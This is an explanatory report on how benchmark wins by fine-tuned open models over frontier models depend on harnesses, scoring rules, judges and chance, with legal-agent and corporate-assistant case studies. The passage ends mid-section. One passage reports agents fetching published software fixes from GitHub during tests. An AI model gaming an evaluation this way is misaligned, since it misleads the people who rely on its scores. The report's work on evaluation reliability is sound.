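# Fine-tuned open models against frontier proprietary models: how much of a benchmark gap comes from the evaluation

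## What is compared when a fine-tuned open model beats a frontier model

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and train further. A frontier proprietary model is one of the strongest models of its time and is available only through its owner's service. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples or rewards from a chosen kind of task. In 2025 and 2026, many developers fine-tuned an open-weight model for one line of work, such as law or customer service, and reported that it beat the frontier models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many of those developers had a product to sell. A reported lead can be accurate but have little to do with the model's ability, because it also depends on the choice of tasks, the setup of the rival model, the scoring rule and luck.

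### How far open models trail before anyone tunes them

Without special tuning, open-weight models trail proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared them in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by their scores on a general index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available proprietary model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The leader that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days.

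The index comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses a table of which test-takers passed which tests to infer how hard each test is and how able each test-taker is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a framework with the same aim, which makes models comparable even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

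So the 93 days are a gap in time, based on general capability, between products the public could use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The figure also grows each day even if neither model changes. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the other 29 are the days that passed afterwards. The index uses each model's highest-scoring effort setting, which a customer watching costs may not choose. Above all, a general index does not measure how the two models compare at reading invoices, or what fine-tuning would add.

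Estimates of the lag vary with the measure used. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) relayed a British government estimate of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Even two indexes from the same firm can disagree. Willison, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), noted that Artificial Analysis's other index had Kimi two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in October, while on the index Raschka used it had not passed that model. Still, the open model starts behind in every one of these estimates, usually by months. A fine-tuned model has to close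 that gap on its chosen work, and often a larger one, since many developers tune models far smaller than Kimi.

### Fine-tuning, and why a specialist can win

Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good work, and its parameters are adjusted to make that work a more probable output. For an agent, a model that acts in many steps with tools, an example is the full record of a job. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, collected such records of software repairs and trained on the 576 in which the repair passed its checks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without example answers to copy, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps of the better attempts more probable. Either form can take little compute with low-rank adaptation, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes. This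 method freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In this report, "base model" means the open model before the fine-tuning in question.

A small fine-tuned model can beat a large general one because it has trained on thousands of examples of the task, while the general model has to infer the task's conventions from instructions. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, fine-tuned open models on tasks from a single software project, Django, with 3,180 training examples per kind of task and 359 test examples from separate parts of the code. Fine-tuning raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score at repairing broken functions from 17.8% to 41.0%, compared with 47.4% for an untuned 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

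In the same experiment, tuning the larger model to complete half-written functions raised its completion score from 60.2% to 74.7% but lowered its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%. Of 18 comparisons on tasks a model had not trained for, 13 came out worse than before. Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's abilities in this way. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all six coding benchmarks, by 7.6 to 20.0 percentage points on the four that appeared after its training data was collected. A score on the benchmark that matches a model's training task therefore doesn't show whether the model learned a broad skill or only one format of one exercise.

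A claim that a tuned model beats a frontier model also needs to specify which frontier model and on what measure. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether models can find faulty steps in a chain of reasoning and identify the type of fault in each. A four-billion-parameter model tuned on the benchmark's own training examples scored 64.8 at identifying the fault type, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.4, but 68.6 at finding the faulty steps, behind GPT-5.4 at 78.5. A headline saying it beat GPT-5.4 would therefore be true on only one of the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro led both models on both measures. One plausible explanation for the small model's mixed results is that tuning taught it the benchmark's categories better than it taught it to find errors.

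### How one score arises

Take a single task: read a supply contract and give the notice period for ending it, in days. The right answer is 90.

Someone chose the task on which the models are compared, and if the fine-tuned model's developer drew the test from the same pool as the training examples, that model has been trained on close variants of every test question. Test answers can also leak to either model, since public benchmarks end up in training data and an agent with internet access can sometimes look the answer up. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts to repair real software. Liu and Han discarded those runs.

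The comparison also depends on the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compares small fine-tuned models with frontier models at labelling relations between the people and things in a text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same prompt templates as the small models, with the permitted labels listed, no worked examples, and a limit of 64 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Using the same prompts still put the frontier models at a disadvantage, because the small models had learned the labelling conventions in training, while the frontier models had to infer them from the label names.

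A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software around the prompt that supplies the model's tools, limits and rules for finishing. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. Testing Claude in the standardised harness therefore favours an open rival by almost ten points.

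Most such figures rest on one run per setup, so they deserve some suspicion. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness. On their larger set of tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within five points. The exceptions went in both directions. The harness OpenCode lowered one model's score by 8 to 9 points and raised another's by 14 over a rival harness on a set of 45 hard tasks. A harness that helps the fine-tuned model may therefore hurt the frontier model or have no effect on it, and only testing can show which. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far rankings of the same models agree when only the harness changes, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though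 the second figure has a very wide margin of error.

A model's output varies from run to run because the model samples its words partly at random. Effort settings and length limits also affect it. OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit coincided with responses that were cut off at the length limit.

A program then has to find the answer in the output. If the parser accepts only a bare number, it will find no answer in "ninety days, under clause 14". Thangarajah and colleagues found an extreme case in which a fine-tuned model scored 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, in the harness it had trained in, but 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode's parser could not read the commands the model had learned to write, so in most attempts nothing happened. An untuned frontier model can fail in the same way when a test requires the format that the fine-tuned model learned.

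The answers are then graded by exact comparison, by running software tests, or by a judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* warns that a fine-tuned model may get higher marks from a judge in its own model family, or in the family of the model that wrote its training data.

The final step is averaging the results, and how this is done can also determine which model wins. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters was compared with GPT-5-mini on grading student essays. For the same set of grades, the Llama model led on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 0.431 to 0.410, but trailed on accuracy by 0.470 to 0.492.

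### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring gives credit only if every condition is met. Loose scoring forgives slips of format, gives partial credit, or asks for a single success. Strictness comes in three kinds:

- Exact format: "90" earns the point and "ninety days" earns nothing.
- All criteria: a memo that meets nine of ten grading criteria counts as a failure.
- Every run: an agent that rebooks a flight correctly in four attempts out of five fails.

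When tasks are graded against a list of criteria, the criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria a model meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every one. When a model attempts each task several times, pass^k is the chance that all k independent attempts succeed. The looser pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

A model's drop from the loose score to the strict one is evidence about its reliability, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the strict score requires. Whether an exact format matters depends on how the output is used. A lawyer does not care whether a notice period is written as a word or a numeral, but a payment system may reject the word. A missed criterion or a failed repeat is more often a real defect, provided the criteria are worth meeting.

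Strict scoring rules can also reveal differences that loose ones hide. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), stronger models varied less from one harness to another when a task counted as done at 80% of the credit (a rank correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation). This relation disappeared when full credit was required (+0.16). A strong model may reach a mostly right answer with any harness but still depend on the harness for a completely right one.

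### Five parts of a gap

A reported gap between a fine-tuned open model and a frontier model can have five sources: capability on the task, how well the testers prompted and equipped each model, the scoring rule, how closely the training tasks match the test tasks, and chance. Most readers attribute the whole gap to capability.

Capability and match are the hardest pair to separate. Developers usually report results on a held-out set, which contains test tasks they kept out of training. This rules out memorised answers, but the training and test sets still share a task distribution, the mix of tasks, formats and labelling conventions behind a test. A specialist model that has learned how one firm labels its documents is better at labelling them, which is a real capability for that firm but mostly match for anyone else.

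The five parts do not simply add up, because each depends on the others. Results from Thangarajah and colleagues illustrate this. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and by SWE-Lego, a version fine-tuned on records from the OpenHands harness.

| | In OpenHands | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base model) | 29.0% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego (fine-tuned) | 52.6% | 8.4% |

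The SWE-Lego developers reported the 52.6% themselves; Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three tests. Fine-tuning raised the score by 23.6 points in OpenHands but lowered it by 10 in OpenCode. Switching from OpenHands to OpenCode lowered the base model's score by 10.6 points. If the two effects added up, the fine-tuned model would have scored about 42% in OpenCode, but it scored 8.4%. No single number can therefore measure the harness's contribution. The parser is a fourth factor, since a more forgiving one would have changed the 8.4% and perhaps none of the other scores.

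*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites gains from training that ranged from 0.6 to 22.6 points for the same model, depending on the harness. In *CoTrace* (2026), a fine-tuned model's score rose from 24.7% to 35.0% when only the harness changed, and the number of tasks on which it submitted nothing fell from 155 to 64. An investigator can change one component, hold the rest fixed, and report the result as true for that setting.

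### Chance, with 120 tasks

If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula by treating the test's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. About 95% of the time, the model's score on the whole pool lies within 1.96 standard errors of its score on the test.

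Suppose a fine-tuned open model passes 78 of 120 tasks (65%) and a frontier model passes 69 (57.5%), a lead of 7.5 points. The standard errors are √(0.65 × 0.35/120), or 4.4 points, and √(0.575 × 0.425/120), or 4.5 points. If the two models had taken different sets of tasks, the standard error of the lead would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.3 points. The 95% interval would then run from −4.8 to +19.8 points, so the frontier model might well be better.

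But they took the same tasks, and this helps. Some tasks are hard for everybody. A task that both models pass, or both fail, adds nothing to the lead, so the luck of drawing an easy or a hard test largely cancels out. The lead depends only on the tasks where the two models part ways. If b is the number that only the fine-tuned model passes and c the number that only the frontier model passes, the lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Two different patterns of results give the same totals of 78 and 69:

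| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 66 | 51 |
| Only the fine-tuned model passes (b) | 12 | 27 |
| Only the frontier model passes (c) | 3 | 18 |
| Both fail | 39 | 24 |
| Lead, in points | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Standard error of the lead | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 95% interval | +1.3 to +13.7 | −3.4 to +18.4 |

The lead is probably real in the left column but could easily be luck in the right. The two totals alone don't show which column applies, so comparisons should go item by item and developers should publish results for each task. When they don't, a reader can use the standard error of a single score as a rough estimate of the standard error of the lead. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the two are usually close. That is about 4.5 points here, so a lead on 120 tasks has to reach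 roughly 9 points, more than the 7.5-point lead, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The formula can understate the standard error, for example when tasks share source material. If the 120 tasks are ten questions on each of twelve contracts, a model that misreads a contract may fail all ten of its questions. In the extreme case, the test holds only twelve independent observations, and the standard error is about three times as large as the formula gives. Miller found a factor of that size on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models to be 40 to 60% too small.

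Averaging several runs reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck in which tasks made it onto the test. For a coding benchmark of 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant lead at about 11 points when the two models' scores are compared separately, 8 when they are compared question by question, and 2 to 4 when the testers also average over many runs. Small tests can also miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a true difference of a dozen points between two setups goes undetected about half the time.

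When a table compares many models, some gaps will look large by luck alone. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public comparison and found that, after correcting for the number of pairs, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

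## A legal agent that leads on partial credit and not on complete tasks

In June 2026, an open-weight model fine-tuned for legal work met more grading criteria on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) than the proprietary models tested against it, but completed slightly fewer whole tasks than the best of them. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, wrote the benchmark and released it that May. It also helped to train the model and published the result.

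### What a LAB task requires

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, modelled LAB on how a law-firm partner assigns work to a junior lawyer. The agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of client files, some irrelevant, and has to produce a document that a lawyer could review. LAB has about 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of law. Experts wrote more than 75,000 yes-or-no criteria for them, about 60 per task. Each task's list of criteria is its rubric, and *RRSI* (2026) gives the length of a rubric as 20 to 100 criteria.

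In one task, a partner wants a report on a fictional $458 million acquisition. Some of the target company's contracts have change-of-control clauses, which give the other party new rights if the company changes hands. The agent has to search eight major contracts and various other papers for these clauses, rate the risk of each clause and recommend what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, with four to nine for each issue. To meet one simple criterion, the report must note that a certain licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. To meet a harder one, it must work out the total financial exposure.

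A judge model decides whether the document meets each criterion. The task counts as complete only if the document meets all of them, a rule that Harvey calls all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", since a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after it closes. Even the best models did badly at first. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1% of tasks complete, and GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%.

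### The fine-tuned GLM-5.1

Harvey and the training company Applied Compute fine-tuned the open-weight model GLM-5.1 with reinforcement learning on LAB tasks. They then tested it on 180 held-out tasks with about 10,000 criteria. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* and Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) report the same scores:

| | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
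|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 before training | 85.3% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.1 after training | 91.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | lower than 91.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 xhigh | lower than 91.3% | lower than 12.6% |

"Max" and "xhigh" are the models' highest effort settings. Both companies confirm that Opus stayed ahead on complete tasks, but the 13.2% figure comes from Blockchain News, a secondary source.

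Opus's lead of 0.6 points is about one task out of 180. With that many tasks, an all-pass rate near 13% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the two models are effectively tied. The trained model's gain of 6.7 points over its own starting point, or about twelve tasks, is more likely to be real. The criterion pass rate is based on 10,000 verdicts. Its standard error would be only 0.3 points if the verdicts were independent, but verdicts on the same memo are not.

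The companies treated the rival models fairly in one important respect by running every model at maximum effort in the same improved harness, which repaired malformed tool calls and reminded the agent to write its document. Nearly all the models scored better in it than in LAB's original harness, though GLM-5.1 did so only after training. But only the trained model had practised in this harness, and some of what it learned was how to use the tools.

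In one task, for example, GLM-5.1 before training wrote its own script to build a Word file, but the script crashed and the model looked for the file in the wrong folder. It met 6.1% of the criteria. The trained model used the document tool supplied with the harness and met 80.3%. This task raised the average criterion pass rate by about 0.4 points, roughly a fifteenth of the total gain, but did not raise the all-pass rate.

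Applied Compute counts 185 criteria across the test set that the model gained by reliably producing an output file, equivalent to just over three whole tasks. The model gained another 243 by giving exact figures where it used to round or miscalculate, and 70 by keeping to facts in the client's documents. Exact figures and faithful use of documents are part of legal competence. Saving the file is also useful, but a rival that already did so could not improve its score this way.

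The choice of judge may also have helped the trained model. GPT-5 Mini judged the final test, and the companies chose it partly because it was cheap enough for reinforcement learning. If it also supplied the training rewards, as seems likely, the model may have learned some of GPT-5 Mini's preferences as well as how to do legal work.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), published two weeks later, reports results on a second version of the benchmark. GLM-5.2, the next general model in the series, and Opus 4.8 each completed 7.5% of tasks, and their scores on criteria were within 0.1 points of each other. Artificial Analysis used different tasks, a different harness and a different judge, so its scores are not comparable with Harvey's. Still, on this version, a general update brought the series level with Opus without Harvey's training.

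### A 27-billion-parameter model

Harvey also worked with Baseten Research on a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B. According to Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, training brought this model into the range of the closed frontier models on 120 held-out tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. This result depends heavily on the harness.

The agent in this harness reads one document at a time. Every few documents, it writes a memo of the facts and open questions so far, which replaces the earlier conversation. This technique, called compaction, lets an agent work through more text than fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Without any training, the harness raised the criterion pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by 5 to 7 points. It multiplied Sonnet's all-pass rate by 2.6 and GPT-5.5's by 3.7. Harvey gave all three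 models the same harness. If it had tested the closed models without compaction, the small model would have looked far stronger against them.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B gained almost nothing from it. Harvey attributes this to the model's poor memos, which left out facts it needed later. The researchers therefore had teacher models do the tasks in the same harness with access to the rubric, and trained Qwen on the records that ended in a complete pass. They wanted Qwen to learn to finish a task, and to do so from a memo.

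In a smaller experiment, 40 steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's criterion pass rate from 42.5% to 63.0%. That model learned to read more of each document and search less, while GLM-5.1 learned to make fewer, more targeted reads. Opposite changes in reading habits can evidently improve a LAB score, depending on what the model did badly before.

### From criteria to complete tasks

If a task has 50 criteria and an agent meets each one independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50. That would be 1.1% at the trained GLM-5.1's 91.3% and 0.04% at its earlier 85.3%. The observed all-pass rates were 12.6% and 5.9%, so the failures must be concentrated in some tasks, with none in others.

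Part of the difference comes from variation in rubric length. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 80, the expected all-pass rate at 91.3% would be 3.3%, because meeting every criterion is much easier on a short rubric. Differences in difficulty between tasks account for more. If the agent met 98.5% of criteria on a quarter of the tasks and 88.9% on the rest, its average would still be 91.3%, but it would complete about 12% of tasks, close to the observed rate.

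Failures on LAB also cluster, because each legal issue has four to nine criteria and an agent that overlooks one clause fails several of them at once. The trained GLM-5.1 completed tasks about as often as it would have if each task had 23 independent criteria. That is far fewer than the 57 criteria in the acquisition example, but more than the nine issues they cover.

Because failed criteria cluster within documents, a model can meet many more criteria and still leave most documents needing correction. Training cut the number of criteria GLM-5.1 failed from about 1,470 of 10,000 to about 870, a fall of 41%, but cut the number of incomplete tasks only from about 169 to 157, or 7%. Incomplete memos missed five or six criteria on average after training, down from almost nine, so a lawyer would have much less to fix in each one but would still have to correct nearly as many.

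By late 2026 both scores had risen. The testing company Vals AI runs LAB on a private set of 120 tasks, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives these results for November 19:

| | Criterion pass rate | Expected all-pass rate with 50 independent criteria | Observed all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 15.2% | 27.1% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 13.9% | 23.3% |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 13.1% | 23.8% |
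| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 11.0% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.6% | 10.3% | 25.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon completed nearly twice as many tasks as expected if criteria were passed or failed independently, while the trained GLM-5.1 completed about twelve times as many as expected. The bunching of failures in the same tasks matters less as models approach a perfect score, since there are fewer failures to bunch. But near a perfect score, small gains in the criterion pass rate greatly increase the share of tasks completed. With 50 independent criteria per task, an agent would need to pass 98.6% of them to complete half of its tasks.

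### When the order changes

Muse Ember has the lowest criterion pass rate of the five models in the table but the second-highest all-pass rate, ahead of Wonder Full, Wonder and Qwen 4 Max. Wonder and Wonder Full also rank in opposite order on the two measures. These reversals could easily be luck. Each of the 120 tasks is worth 0.8 points, the standard error of a 25% all-pass rate is about 4 points, and the largest reversal, between Muse Ember and Qwen 4 Max, is 3.75 points.

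Better evidence comes from Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, who ran all 1,251 public LAB tasks. They compared ordinary agent harnesses with Parthenon, their own addition to those harnesses, which supplies legal checklists, reference data and programs that check dates, sums and citations. Four of their ten set-ups make the point:

| | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini with Parthenon | 82.0% | 3.4% |
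| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without Parthenon | 82.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with Parthenon | 89.9% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Parthenon | 90.2% | 12.0% |

The first two set-ups differ by less than a point on criteria, but Sonnet completed 148 tasks and GPT-5.4-mini completed only 42. With so many tasks, chance cannot plausibly explain that gap. GPT-5.5 with Parthenon scored 7 points higher than plain Sonnet on criteria but completed slightly fewer tasks.

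Parthenon raised Sonnet's criterion pass rate by 7.4 points, but Sonnet completed only two more of the 1,251 tasks. Training raised GLM-5.1's criterion pass rate by 6.0 points and doubled its all-pass rate. Almost all of the extra criteria Sonnet met must have been in memos that still failed on something else, or gains on some tasks must have been offset by losses on others. A gain in criterion pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how many more tasks a model will complete, even on the same benchmark.

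### How strict grading magnifies a judge's errors

Suppose a memo meets all 50 criteria, but the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each one. If the errors are independent, the memo passes with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct work. Together they pass about 60% of it, though no single check looks faulty. The opposite error, passing a criterion that the memo misses, matters most when a memo has only one defect, because a memo with six defects needs six such errors to pass.

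To choose a judge for GLM-5.1, Applied Compute compared candidates on 50 tasks with more than 2,500 criteria. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed on over 95% of criteria, and GPT-5 Mini matched their shared verdicts more than 97% of the time. If half of the remaining 3% were wrongful failures scattered at random, only about 47% of perfect 50-criterion memos would pass. The comparison also left out the criteria on which GPT-5.5 and Opus disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. Even the same judge could give different verdicts on the same work, though the four best judges repeated theirs at least 98.9% of the time. Applied Compute graded each result three times and averaged the grades.

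Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement with lawyers. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked three model judges against the majority view of three attorneys on 341 criteria in *Legal Research Bench*, a separate benchmark from Vals AI. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 7.0% of the criteria and wrongly passed 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two judges on Vals's version of LAB, wrongly failed 10.3% and wrongly passed 3.2%. The attorneys agreed with each other only 83.4% of the time. Two investment bankers agreed more often, on 92.1% of 2,464 criteria, in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Even at that rate, if their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every line of a 50-criterion rubric less than 2% of the time.

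Errors on this scale lower all-pass scores less than they would if they fell at random on otherwise perfect work. Most work is far from perfect, and a memo that misses six criteria fails whether or not the judge gets a seventh wrong. Drozdov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and the attorneys agreed on whether a whole answer was complete in 86.7% of 45 cases, about as often as they agreed on single criteria. However, the rubrics in that study average about nine criteria, far fewer than LAB's. A strict judge also lowers a good model's all-pass score more than a bad model's, and the problem grows as models improve, because only a good model produces many memos that would pass but for one wrong verdict.

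Vals's version of LAB has GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each judge what share of tasks meet every criterion, then averages the two shares. This makes it harder for one judge to favour models from its own family, but it doesn't make the scoring less strict. If each judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria, perfect work still averages 60%. Requiring both judges to pass every criterion would lower that to about 37%.

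Faulty criteria have a similar effect. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set of 120 tasks. If the private rubrics are about as long as the public ones, these made up roughly one criterion in 400, too few to change the criterion pass rate much. But if each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to complete. Vals also fixed a bug that had kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in Word files, which mattered for tasks that required edits to a contract.

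Judges also sometimes add requirements. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an answer correctly described a filter for copied public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary safeguard, which the criterion did not require.

Perhaps the fault is more often in the rubric. Asgari and colleagues had judges grade security reports known to be correct. Hand-written checks passed 96 to 98% of the reports, while checks written by a language model passed only 2 to 8%, mostly because they required content that nobody had asked for. Changing the judge shifted the result by only a few points. LAB's criteria come from experts, which should help, but the experts missed the 17 unsolvable ones.

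### How much one missed criterion matters

Harvey's case for all-pass grading is strongest when the reader cannot see what is missing. A board that gets a memo listing nine of ten risks has no way of knowing about the tenth. If it relies on the memo, the missing risk may do more harm than the other nine would have.

But not all of LAB's criteria are of that kind. They include severity ratings and choices of format as well as facts and deadlines, and under all-pass grading, failing any one of them fails the task. Geng and Liu used the judge's stated reasons to sort the criteria that GPT-5.5 failed in an ordinary harness. About 8% of the failures were due to format and other problems with the document itself, and about 40% were due to missing facts and wrong or missing numbers and dates. Trivial formatting therefore doesn't explain most of the failures, although a missing fact can also be trivial.

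*Legal Research Bench* weights its criteria, which helps separate serious failures from the rest. Its attorneys gave each criterion one to three points, with three for the central legal conclusions. Of the failed answers, 41% missed at least one three-point criterion. About 6% met every criterion and failed only because a cited link was invalid or led to the wrong source. Roughly half got the central points right but missed a lower-weight criterion. Drozdov and colleagues reply that even these criteria often require a specific statute or authority, which a lawyer would need. That is a fair point, but an answer with the right conclusion and one missing authority is still better than an answer with the wrong conclusion.

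The all-pass rate also depends on how finely a rubric divides the work. On the same benchmark, models completed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with thirteen or more. Questions with longer rubrics may be harder, but part of the drop occurs because each added criterion is another chance to fail. The all-pass rates of 12.6% on LAB and 42.9% on *Legal Research Bench*, where Opus 4.8 led, therefore don't show which set of legal work is harder.

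Several scoring rules lie between the two extremes. *KWBench* (2026) divides the fifteen criteria for each task into five mandatory, five good to have and five ideal. When Asgari and colleagues forgave a single failed check, the share of correct reports that passed one set of generated checks rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, passes a task at a threshold of 85% of the available score, provided that no component scores very low. Of 1,463 runs, 53.9% would have passed at a threshold of 75%, 31.7% at 85% and 7.4% at 95%. The ranking of the models hardly changed between 75% and 90%, but became noticeably less stable at 95%. A very strict rule may therefore change which model wins partly because so few runs pass that the result depends on chance.

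Which measure matters more to a law firm depends on whether a lawyer reviews the memo. If it goes out without review, the all-pass rate is closer to what matters, and at 12.6% and 13.2%, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.8 are both far below an acceptable level. If a lawyer checks every draft, the number and seriousness of the errors matter more, and GLM-5.1's higher criterion pass rate may be an advantage, especially if the model is cheaper to run. Neither score shows how many memos need one small correction and how many need rewriting. Harvey could show this by publishing how many tasks each model failed by one criterion, two, three and so on, and which criteria it missed.

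## A corporate assistant: exact instructions and loosely judged ones

The Russian company T-Tech runs an AI assistant on its own hardware because data rules keep it from using an outside service. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-32B for the assistant. The tuned model handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications, which is half of the platform's traffic. On T-Tech's own test, fine-tuning made the model much better at following instructions that code can check, but only a little better at following those that take judgement.

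T-Tech compared its assistant with Qwen3-32B before tuning, T-Tech's previous model and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with about seven times as many parameters. None of these models is proprietary, so the comparison doesn't show how the assistant performs against a frontier proprietary model. The case still illustrates how much a reported lead can depend on which instructions the score covers.

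### Two scores for two kinds of instruction

T-Tech had annotators sort 2,500 responses by their main fault. Formatting errors, such as a missing field or an answer of the wrong length, made up 21.0%. Another 16.9% broke instructions about content, such as the tone to take or words to avoid.

To build the test, the engineers took real requests, had a language model list the constraints in each, and generated a program to check each constraint. About a third of the requests passed the quality checks. The final test has 1,000 prompts and about 1,800 constraints. Many concern JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data in named fields.

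Strict-IF (for "instruction following") measures how often a model meets these constraints. Loose-IF uses a judge model to grade constraints that code cannot check, such as tone, role and prohibited content.

| | Strict-IF, whole prompts | Strict-IF, single constraints | Loose-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base model) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| T-Tech's tuned model | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
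| Qwen3-235B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Tuning added 13 points to the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint and 6 points to its Loose-IF score. With 1,000 prompts, each score has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the tuned model and Qwen3-235B are statistically tied on the share of prompts with every constraint met. If Loose-IF covers a similar number of prompts, Qwen3-235B's 8-point lead on that score is too large to be due to chance.

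The paper's abstract reports that the tuned model leads on instruction following, 0.85 to 0.83. These figures appear to be averages of the two strict columns, which leaves out the score on which the larger model is clearly ahead. The lead also comes entirely from the scoring of individual constraints. The tuned model failed about 190 prompts and 200 constraints, roughly one per failed prompt. Qwen3-235B failed about 180 prompts but 300 constraints, probably because it failed several at once when its output could not be read as JSON. An application that rejects any output containing an error would not benefit from the tuned model's lead on individual constraints.

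Much of the improvement was also available without training. When Qwen3-32B was allowed to reason before answering, it gained 9 of the 13 points on whole prompts and 4 of the 6 on Loose-IF. T-Tech ruled out reasoning because it makes answers slower and more expensive. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the base model with reasoning, without the added time and expense.

### Why the strict score rose more

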